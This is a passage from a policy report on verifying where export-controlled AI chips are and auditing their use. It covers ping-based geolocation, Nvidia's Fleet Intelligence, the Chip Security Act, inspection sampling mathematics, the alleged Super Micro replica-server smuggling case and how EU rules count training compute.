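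IAPS acknowledges that GPS is more precise than the delay method, but Transformer explains that GPS signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data center's walls. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighboring machines regularly check that the others are still there. A smuggler would have to move the whole group together to avoid detection. Because this approach only shows that the machines are together, a checker would still need to locate at least one of them by other means.

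Developers have tried the delay method on H100s. Transformer reports that the demonstration succeeded, using landmarks on Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs on Google's servers. A regulator might therefore avoid building a new network of landmarks, but it would then rely on Google to report the landmarks' locations accurately. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) cites the H100 demonstrations as a reason to adopt the method.

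Transformer doesn't give a measured accuracy for the trial, so the trial is evidence that H100s can sign and return challenges over the internet, but not that the results are precise. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location checks in general at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A single landmark could give a bound that tight only if the whole round trip, including the signature, took about 0.2 ms.

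An accuracy of 20 miles is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Johor Bahru from Singapore, just across the strait, or one data center from another in the same business park. A registry could use delay measurements to confirm the country for most entries, but it would need a visit or other evidence to confirm the site.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built a tool that does some of this. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it before its release as an optional software update that would estimate a chip's location from delays in communicating with servers run by Nvidia. The company planned to start with Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to support older ones.

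Early on, Nvidia's monitoring software looked like a poor defense against smuggling. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that operators could decline to install it. It was mainly meant to help them run their data centers, for example by finding overheating chips or servers with mismatched drivers.

NVIDIA (2026) announced in May that the tool, Fleet Intelligence, was generally available. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects readings from the chips and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the operator sees its whole inventory on a dashboard. The agent also uses Nvidia's attestation software to check the chips' integrity. Nvidia published the agent's source code so that customers can inspect it.

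According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Fleet Intelligence works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but includes cryptographic attestation only for the last two. For Hopper chips such as the H100, Nvidia would rely on readings from software on the operator's own server, with no signature from the chip. The H100 trials suggest Nvidia could close this gap.

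Nvidia has gradually made the tool less voluntary. In November 2026, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to chips. Nvidia still didn't automatically receive location data from every customer who used the software.

On 30 November, three days before Huang's public Senate hearing, Nvidia expanded its chip tracking. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that some cloud companies outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify which chips they have and where they are, for audits by the US Commerce Department. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", which specialize in renting out AI chips. Nvidia also said it would check customers'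 sites after delivery, and that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs.

Even if all 100,000 were B200s, each equivalent to a little over two H100s, they would make up only about 1 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, based on Epoch's estimates. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more chips than that. The new requirement should raise the 100,000 figure, but Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company didn't disclose any enforcement procedure or penalties.

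The choice of customers also leaves gaps, because a smuggler's shell company that buys through a reseller has no reason to install the tool or seek a partnership with Nvidia. The requirement will work best on established neoclouds that want to keep buying chips.

The audits would also be more convincing if BIS received the signed replies and the raw delay measurements instead of a summary from Nvidia. Nvidia would be checking its own customers, and its statements about Megaspeed's chips have changed. According to TecnoAndroid, it also hasn't explained exactly how it will verify locations during an audit.

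### What the Chip Security Act would accept

Congress may soon require some form of verification. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would mandate "a location verification mechanism on export-controlled advanced chips" (quoted in AI Frontiers, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists export certificates, periodic check-ins with a server and software-based authentication among the mechanisms that could satisfy the original bill.

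The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the revised bill's main provisions. The Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The original bill allowed only 180 days, according to Transformer. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count.

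Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) groups the accepted methods into facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based location signals. An attestation here is a company's statement about where its chips are, not a reply signed by the chip. Ping-based checks are the delay method described above. Rehman explains that one method is enough and that the Commerce Department decides which.

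That choice largely determines how accurate the record will be. If the department accepts company statements, a smuggler's shell company can sign a false one, like any other export paper. If it requires delay checks backed by the chip's own key, the shell company has to keep the chips where they are supposed to be or explain why they have stopped responding.

Two phrases in the committee's text limit the duty. Verification has to be reliable only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the department must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. The second limit probably favors software that uses keys already inside the chips, because a new chip design wouldn't be ready by then. The requirement applies when a chip moves, so a chip already installed abroad appears to fall outside it until someone sells or ships it.

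The bill's second source of evidence is the manufacturers, which would have to give the government any credible information about possible diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Commerce Department would also have to study further safeguards against theft and misuse.

By 4 December 2026 the bill had cleared the main obstacle to its inclusion in the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker who needed to agree, had approved its inclusion the day before. Her sources said the negotiators had made minimal changes. The negotiators had not yet released the text but expected to within days, so the committee version was still the best public guide to the details.

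The Chip Security Act was not yet law, although Congress has passed the defense bill every year for half a century. Eastland describes the final requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion. This wording allows an inventory tool instead of a location check, and an inventory tool may be much easier to fool.

### Pings and inspections compared

Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote a CSET report with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen that looked at which methods for tracking chips the government should fund. They assessed physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation covers GPS, delay checks, and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

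The CSET researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also had problems with accuracy or verifiability. The report recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, which would limit them to those two.

If Fleet Intelligence mainly reports an operator's inventory, it belongs to a category that CSET considers insecure. It is closer to the category that passed if it combines signed replies with delays measured from Nvidia's servers. The first description seems more accurate for Hopper chips, which don't get cryptographic attestation.

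CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. This is probably because another challenge costs almost nothing once the software and landmarks are in place, whereas each inspection requires someone to travel to a building and look inside machines. If the landmarks cost $12.5 million a year and covered a million exported chips, that would be $12.50 per chip a year.

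A simulation with so many scenarios can still be wrong in all of them if they share a mistaken assumption, for example about how often smugglers will defeat the check. A cheap method could also find more chips per dollar and still miss a large operation that a good inspector would have caught. Feldgoise himself told Tavenner that ping-based checks have serious limitations.

Perhaps for that reason, CSET doesn't recommend relying on them alone and prefers a system that adds a small number of physical inspections. The two methods work well together because inspectors can first visit the sites where chips have stopped replying or reply too late. Inspectors still have to find out why, and they can be fooled in ways that software can't.

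### Is it feasible?

Industry groups have objected to the bill from the start. Transformer reports that in July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility first. In March 2026, the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America.

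Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him something different in private. He says their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this," but that the company never put this in writing. Foster has an interest in the bill's success, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. The company's own actions are stronger evidence, since it could hardly require foreign neoclouds to verify their chips' locations if the technology didn't work at all.

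Some of the concern was about timing, because major changes to a chip's design typically take two or three years, which would have made the original 180-day deadline impossible to meet. But Transformer quotes James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with risks from AI, as saying that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in the chips. IAPS estimated that a systematic rollout might take as little as six months. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several methods that could be in use in about a year, which would fit the deadline in the committee's version.

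None of this shows that the checks will work reliably on millions of chips, many of them behind firewalls or in countries with poor connections. The association was fair to call a mandatory system at that scale "untested", but "infeasible" is hard to defend as a description of the basic method.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a different objection, that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is correct, and a delay check can't tell which. But smugglers also carry chips across borders, and a check that makes this harder is useful even if officials need separate rules for remote access. The essay also says that tracking would need vast infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 500 servers or fewer.

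### Backdoors, trust and privacy

China's main cybersecurity regulator has questioned whether location features could serve as backdoors that let the United States into secure systems, TRT World reports. According to Transformer, Nvidia has said that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and that both are bad ideas for GPUs.

For a delay check, the chip has to sign a random number and a report of its state, but it doesn't have to accept outside commands or reveal a customer's data. Jacobs reports that Nvidia's tool can't disable a chip or change how it behaves. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says the bill explicitly forbids backdoors. The fund also rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device whose built-in keys would have let American officials read private messages.

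These replies address the technical charge better than the political one. Publishing the agent's code lets customers examine it, but they still have to trust the chip's firmware and Nvidia's cloud service. A foreign government may also object to the location data, because a list of where a country keeps its most powerful computers is valuable intelligence even if nobody can switch them off.

Nvidia worries that such distrust could drive customers away, and some critics of the bill expect buyers to turn to Huawei. Transformer replied in 2025 that Chinese chips remained far behind American ones in quality and scale. That argument holds only while the gap lasts, and China is working to close it. The distrust might ease if an independent body ran the landmarks and told each government only whether a chip was in an allowed country, but the United States would then have to rely on that body's honesty.

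Customers' privacy depends on how much the system collects. Transformer notes that delay checks don't reveal a chip's exact location or expose the data it processes. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) likens the American plan to Apple's Find My, but a delay check is less precise, placing the chip somewhere within a circle that may be hundreds of kilometers wide.

Fleet Intelligence also collects readings of power, temperature, memory use and how busy each chip is, according to NVIDIA. A competitor with several months of these readings could tell when a cloud company was short of customers or when a tenant began a large training run. A regulator that only wants to know where the chips are could ask for the signed reply and its timing, and leave the other readings with the operator.

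## Auditing the record against the hardware

In August 2025, an audit of a Southeast Asian company recorded 2,107 Super Micro servers in its warehouses. They were supposed to contain restricted Nvidia chips. American prosecutors allege that the machines on display were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China.

### The Super Micro charges

The allegation comes from an indictment that a federal court in New York unsealed in March 2026. It charges Yih-Shyan Liaw, a cofounder and board member of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the customer, "Company-1", bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. Prosecutors say at least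 $510 million of those servers went on to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

Super Micro's compliance staff had already put shipments on hold and begun audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds, and Chang allegedly helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data center space.

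*Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" Super Micro employee to do the first audit, in late 2024. During the stricter audit of August 2025, the compliance employee was allegedly off site, being entertained at Company-1's expense. According to the California station KION's account of the indictment, Sun photographed and filmed the staged servers for that employee. BIS sent its own officer in December 2025. Prosecutors say that Sun and others relabeled some of the same replicas for this visit, and that Sun lied to the officer about who he was.

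The published accounts disagree about where the number 2,107 came from. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* attributes it to Super Micro's compliance team, but Gerut traces it to a text message from Sun to Liaw. If Sun's message is the only source, the number is a defendant's boast rather than an audit result. The Justice Department also refers to thousands of replicas, while Gerut's account of the August audit describes hundreds.

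Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November 2026 and reports that Sun must testify if prosecutors ask him to. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang remains at large. No court has yet determined how many of the 2,107 servers were replicas.

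Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro. *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) calls the company a victim of a scheme that deceived both its compliance team and federal authorities. The Justice Department says only that the men tried to pass the government's inspection, so it isn't clear whether they fooled the BIS officer.

In a separate case, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people on 24 August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips, a later Blackwell model, entered China, according to EconoTimes. A partial diversion is harder to notice than a complete one, because an inspector who looks at only a few servers may happen to see genuine ones.

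### How many servers to check

An inspector doesn't have to test every server to find a large diversion. Suppose the registry lists *N* servers at a site, *D* of them are missing or fake, and the inspector picks *n* at random. C(*N*, *n*) is the number of different samples she could draw, and C(*N* − *D*, *n*) is the number that contain only genuine servers. Her chance of picking at least one bad entry is

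*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

For example, if 2 of 10 recorded servers are missing and an auditor checks 3 at random, 56 of the 120 possible samples include neither missing server. Her chance of finding a problem is therefore 64 in 120, or 53 percent.

If a tenth of the 2,107 servers on the list are missing, she needs 29 checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing server. If only a hundredth (21 servers) are missing, she needs about 280 checks for the same chance, and if only one is missing, she needs 2,002. In the Taiwanese case, four random checks among the 130 servers would have had a 97 percent chance of including at least one of the 74 that allegedly went to China.

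The number of checks needed depends little on the size of the site if the missing share stays the same. At a site with 100,000 servers, detecting a loss of one in a hundred, or 1,000 servers, would take about 298 checks. Detecting a loss of 21 servers would take about 13,300. Those 21 servers hold about 168 chips, a small loss for a country but still valuable to a smuggler. A regulator therefore has to decide how many missing chips would matter before it can say how large a sample is enough.

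A clean sample is also easy to misread. After 29 successful checks, the inspector can say that she would probably have found a problem if a tenth of the servers were missing. But she can't conclude that there is a 95 percent chance that all the servers are there, and she would usually have missed a loss of 20 servers.

The formula works only if the inspector draws the sample at random from the whole list. Company-1's servers were supposedly in three warehouses. An inspector who checked servers in only one warehouse would learn nothing about the other two, and an operator who chose the servers for her could pick ones that would pass.

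She also has to check in both directions. She can find missing chips by starting from the registry entries, but to find unlisted ones she has to start from the racks and look up what she sees. Export officials care most about missing chips, while the parties to an international agreement would worry more about unlisted ones.

### Checks that a replica can pass

All of these numbers assume that the inspector recognizes a false server when she picks one. Let *q* be the chance that a false server passes her check. If her sample contains *k* false servers, she misses all of them only when the check fails *k* times in a row, which has probability *q*^*k* if the failures are independent. Her overall chance of finding at least one is

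*P* = 1 − Σ *p*(*k*) × *q*^*k*

where *p*(*k*) is the chance that the sample contains exactly *k* false servers, and the sum runs over every possible *k*. The table shows how many of the 2,107 servers she has to check for a 95 percent chance of success.

| Chance that a false server passes | One in ten is false | One in a hundred is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | About 280 |
| 50 percent | About 60 | About 560 |
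| 90 percent | About 300 | Impossible (89 percent after checking all 2,107) |
| 100 percent | Impossible | Impossible |

In the last row, the inspector reads only labels, and every replica has a convincing one. Then *q* is 1, so every term *q*^*k* is 1 and *P* is zero for any sample size. Even reading all 2,107 labels would not reveal a replica. If nearly all of the servers were replicas, as the charges suggest, switching on almost any one of them would have exposed the scheme.

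The middle rows are probably too optimistic because their calculation assumes that failures are independent. A replica good enough to pass a check once will usually pass it every time. If there is a 50 percent chance that the operator has found a way to defeat the whole method, no sample can raise the chance of detection above 50 percent. The inspector would then gain more from adding a different kind of check than from repeating the first one.

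A better check can take less time overall. Reading 2,107 labels at a minute each takes about 35 hours. If it takes half an hour to switch on a server and get signed replies from its chips, checking 29 servers takes less than 15 hours. The inspector should get replies from all eight chips in each server, because a smuggler might remove only some of them.

Testing real servers will also produce false alarms. If 1 percent are broken at any time, a sample of 280 will include about three that don't respond. The inspector has to find out whether each one is broken or fake, for instance by opening it and sending the chips to the manufacturer.

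### Balancing the books for chips and for computation

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to make sure that countries don't divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. Its inspectors compare each plant's books with its stock over a set period:

unexplained difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The same subtraction works for a data center. Suppose one starts the quarter with 10,000 chips, receives 2,400 and sends away 300 for repair, resale or scrapping. It should have 12,100 left. If inspectors find 12,050, 50 chips are unexplained. Chips can be counted exactly, so the difference should be zero, and the operator can't attribute the gap to measurement error. Inspectors should compare serial numbers as well as totals, since the total stays the same if somebody replaces 50 registered chips with 50 others.

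Nvidia's first audit of Megaspeed left at least 50,000 imported chips unaccounted for, assuming Megaspeed began with none and reported no onward shipments. Some of those chips could have been in transit or in warehouses Nvidia hadn't yet visited, and the import figure could also be wrong. Nvidia's later claim to have identified nearly all of the chips is consistent with an innocent explanation, but Nvidia gave no final count, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the difference. These are also a supplier's findings about its own customer, and no court has tested them.

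A difference of zero can be just as misleading, because it is only as reliable as the check on the closing stock. If Company-1 reported that it had received 2,107 servers and shipped none, an inspector who counted 2,107 boxes would have found that its books balanced.

At plants that process nuclear material in bulk, the difference is almost never zero. A reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel by dissolving the fuel in acid, so inspectors must measure the contents of tanks and pipes. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements could be off by 1 percent. Even if nothing is missing, the books may be off by up to 80 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, so ten times that amount could disappear within the measurement error. If the plant doubled its output without measuring more accurately, the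 possible error would double too.

Computation has the same problem. A site with 30,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed performs about 10^24 FLOP a day, or 3.7 × 10^26 a year. If an auditor's estimate of that work is off by 5 percent, the error is about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP a year, enough to hide a training run above the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

Checking the record against the hardware every month would expose a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP completed within one month, because the monthly band is only about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. But a developer could spread the same run over a year, adding about 8 × 10^23 FLOP a month, which is within the band.

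Adding up the twelve months can reveal the hidden run, depending on the kind of error. Random errors partly cancel out, so the band for the year is the monthly band times the square root of 12, or about 5.4 × 10^24, which is too small to hide the run. A badly calibrated meter makes the same error every month, so the errors add up in full to 1.9 × 10^25, enough to hide it. An auditor should therefore calibrate the instruments independently before relying on a long series of readings.

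Computation also has no opening or closing stock, because nobody can save an unused hour of chip time for later. An auditor has to start from the most computation the chips could have done during the period and subtract the declared work and the idle time.

Chips and computation therefore need different audits. For chips, the auditor counts objects, tests some of them, and investigates every discrepancy. For computation, she has to estimate the error of each measurement and decide in advance how large a discrepancy will trigger an investigation. If she sets that level too low, she will accuse honest operators, and if she sets it too high, she will miss real training runs.

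### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Super Micro was auditing one of its own large customers. Company-1 was its 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, bringing in $99.7 million in revenue, according to Gerut. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the alleged front company accounted for about 5 percent of Super Micro's sales from 2024 to 2025. A compliance officer who stopped the shipments would have cost Super Micro those sales.

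Super Micro had also broken export rules before. In 2006 it pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai, and paid three agencies a total of about $455,000. By then it had set up an in-house export control program. A commentator told Fortune (2026) that its compliance function apparently didn't detect the later scheme. But the holds on shipments suggest that some staff were suspicious and lacked the authority to enforce their decisions.

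After the indictment, Super Micro's independent directors ran their own investigation with an outside law firm and forensic accountants. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that they found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the alleged smuggling. Super Micro dismissed some employees for breaking its policies but published few details. The directors could read company emails and accounts, which a warehouse inspector can't do, but their conclusion about what managers knew doesn't establish where the servers are.

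An earlier investigation, from 2024, is a better test of this kind of inquiry. A board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone at Super Micro had tried to evade export controls. According to prosecutors' dates, the smuggling was already under way. By the sampling formula, if one export transaction in 20 had been a diversion, a random sample of 11 would have had only a 43 percent chance of including at least one. Even then, the reviewer would have had to recognize it from papers prepared to look genuine.

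A regulator could reduce these conflicts by randomly assigning auditors to sites from an approved list. Sellers and data center operators would pay into a common fund, which would cover a fixed fee for each auditor regardless of the findings. A levy of 0.1 percent on Company-1's purchases would have raised $2.5 million, enough to pay for many visits. The regulator could also forbid auditors to sell other services to the companies they inspect, since Genscape's troubles with biodiesel showed how commercial ties can weaken a warning. It could also have a second team repeat a few audits without telling the first team.

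Sellers have a reasonable argument for staying involved. Super Micro's engineers know its servers better than anyone else and could probably spot a replica faster than an accountant. The seller could supply the test equipment and train the auditors, while the regulator chooses the auditor and the servers to test.

An independent inspector alone wouldn't have been enough, because the BIS officer who came in December 2025 didn't work for Super Micro or Company-1. Even an honest inspector needs a check that a replica can't pass and the legal power to demand answers. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November 2026 that Super Micro had cooperated only to a limited extent with its investigation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Super Micro says it has been responsive.

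### Advance notice

Staging a false inventory takes labor. Sun allegedly estimated that he would need about 100 people for the August 2025 audit, Gerut reports. An operator can find that many people in a few weeks but hardly in a few hours. Deceiving inspectors again may take less work, because the replicas already exist. Prosecutors cite a recording from 18 December of preparations for the BIS inspection, and EconoTimes describes that date as the eve of the visit. A day's notice may therefore be too much at a site where a false inventory has already been staged.

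Surprise inspections are hard to carry out in other countries. An American officer can't walk into a Malaysian warehouse without permission, and each person who arranges the visit could warn the operator. Data centers also have legitimate reasons to want notice, since an inspector needs an escort and a test may interrupt a customer's work.

One compromise is to agree on a period of several weeks in which a visit may happen, and to name the site only on the morning of the visit. The inspector would choose the servers after she arrives. If a chosen server is busy, she could seal it and return when the job has finished. When a company has several sites, teams should arrive at all of them at once, so that nobody can move servers between them.

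Photos and videos supplied by the company under inspection are a poor substitute for a visit. The company decides what to film, and a good replica looks like a real server on camera.

### Evidence from outside the building

Power use would have been a useful clue in the Super Micro case. If 2,107 servers each contain eight H100s, the chips alone draw up to 11.8 megawatts when running. Servers still in their boxes draw no power. A company may store new servers for a few weeks while it waits for space, but AI chips lose value quickly, so an auditor who finds thousands of them in warehouses should ask when and where they will be used.

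She should then check the answer with somebody else. The owner of the building can tell her whether a lease is genuine, and the power company can tell her how much electricity the site has used. In Megaspeed's case, two data center operators contradicted Nvidia's account by saying they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. A high electricity bill doesn't prove that the right chips are there, because an operator could run older chips, or even heaters, to use the expected amount of power.

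Network traffic is harder to interpret. A site that answers users' questions exchanges data with the outside world all day, while one that trains a model may exchange very little, even though its servers send each other enormous amounts. An auditor could ask for readings from the switches that connect the servers. Steady traffic among 2,000 machines would be strong evidence that the room isn't full of empty cases, but the operator controls those switches and could alter the readings.

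Repairs may leave a more reliable trail. If 3 percent of chips fail each year, 2,107 servers with roughly 17,000 chips should need about 500 chip repairs or replacements a year. Nvidia said in a statement reported by AP that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, so a customer that buys thousands of servers and almost never asks for a repair is worth a visit. A smuggler could report some false faults, but would then have to send in broken chips with the right keys.

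The strongest evidence an inspector can get during a visit is a signed reply from the chip itself. She should first disconnect the chosen server from every outside network, then send the chip a challenge from her own computer. If the server were still connected, a replica could forward the challenge to the real chip in another country and pass on its answer. She can also give the server a large calculation with a known answer and a time limit. A replica without working chips would fail both tests.

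Belfield suggests that inspectors also look for tampering with the chips' security features and compare their findings with anonymized reports of how the data center has used its chips. A site that reports 10,000 busy chips but can show inspectors only 8,000 would need to explain the difference.

Several weak pieces of evidence can be convincing together if they come from different people. Suppose checks of power records, a landlord's statement and repair records would each fail to detect a false site 30 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three would fail only 2.7 percent of the time. If the operator supplied all three, one well-prepared lie could make every check fail, and the combined failure rate could rise back to nearly 30 percent.

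### How many visits an inspectorate can make

Inspectors can find problems only at the sites they visit. Suppose a region has 1,000 sites, smugglers control ten of them, and inspectors visit 50 at random each year. The chance that they visit at least one of the ten is about 40 percent. If each visit to a smuggler-controlled site has a 95 percent chance of exposing it, the chance of exposing at least one is about 38 percent. In this case, the inspectorate would gain much more from visiting more sites than from testing more servers at each one.

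Inspectors would be more likely to catch smuggling if they chose sites by warning signs. Company-1 had several, including rapid growth, large orders and doubtful leases, and Super Micro's staff acted on some of them. But smugglers learn what attracts attention and can split their orders among several small companies. An inspectorate should therefore choose some sites at random, so that no company can be sure of avoiding a visit.

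Regular visits require few staff relative to the value of the chips. Two inspectors working separately can finish 29 half-hour tests in a day, or 280 in about nine days. With travel and paperwork, a visit would take them roughly one week for the smaller sample and two and a half weeks for the larger. If each pair works 44 weeks a year, visiting all 1,000 sites annually requires about 23 pairs for the smaller sample or 57 for the larger.

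BIS would need that capacity in several countries at once. Its licensing rule of November 2026 covers four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, and it could make inspections a condition of each license. Convergence Analysis judged BIS severely underfunded before this increase in its work.

The Super Micro case suggests that visits have come late. Sun and others began the scheme around October 2023, according to The Indian Express's report on the indictment. BIS didn't inspect until December 2025, and by then Company-1 had bought about $2.5 billion of servers. Some of the delay may have been deliberate, since investigators sometimes let a suspect continue while they collect evidence, and the charges followed three months after the visit. Even so, an inspection within weeks of the first large delivery might have stopped most of the later ones.

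## Deciding what counts as training compute, and whose it is

An inspector can count chips without knowing what they were used for, but to certify that a developer trained a model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, someone must first decide which calculations count as training and which company to attribute them to. Depending on those decisions, two honest accountants with the same complete logs can reach figures that differ more than tenfold.

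### From the model and from the hardware

A developer can calculate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter (the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each one. This gives

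*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *C* is the training compute, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.

An auditor can also start from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* each chip's peak speed and *U* the utilization, meaning the average share of that peak the chips achieve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give both formulas.

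Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, to try both. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The Austrian regulator RTR has the same estimate, according to the German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time and a utilization of 38 to 43 percent. At 40 percent, the hardware formula gives

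(30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware figure is 16 percent higher. The two figures would match if the chips had averaged about 34.5 percent of their peak. Meta's range probably describes the run while it was going well, whereas the chip-hours probably include time lost to crashes and restarts. The model formula also gives a slightly low figure because it leaves out operations that depend on how much text the model processes at once.

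Utilization is usually the least certain number. The Commission assumes 50 percent in its examples, which would put Llama at 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. For one example, an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 hours of H100 time, the Commission gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the other formula, using that much compute would have taken about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the largest token count given for any other model on the list. The chips probably ran well below 50 percent of their peak, so the Commission's figure may be several times too high.

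An auditor also has to check how "utilization" is defined in a log. Monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip is doing any work, which can be close to 100 percent while the chip runs at 40 percent of its peak speed.

The model formula can also be wrong for mixtures of experts, which are models that use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, putting the full trillion into the formula overstates the compute twentyfold.

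The guidelines accept any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent. Both Llama results at 40 percent utilization or less fit comfortably inside that margin. But a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. (The next section covers how outsiders can check a declared figure.)

### The European rules

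The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. It generally considers a model "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video. For this threshold, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, they count cumulative compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and generating synthetic training data.

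A developer has to estimate the cumulative figure before the main training run starts. If it expects the figure to pass 10^25, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it calculated the figure.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't learn or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The Commission chose a relative test because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the new provider has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model poses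 systemic risk, the guidelines require the new provider to notify the Commission and take on the duties for such models.

The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act gave companies more time on high-risk systems but didn't defer the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The guidelines are dated 18 July 2025, though Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another. The 10^23 threshold it describes is the same as the one in the guidelines.

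The 10^25 threshold may change. In April, Bertuzzi (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold because tens of models were about to pass it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

### California and New York

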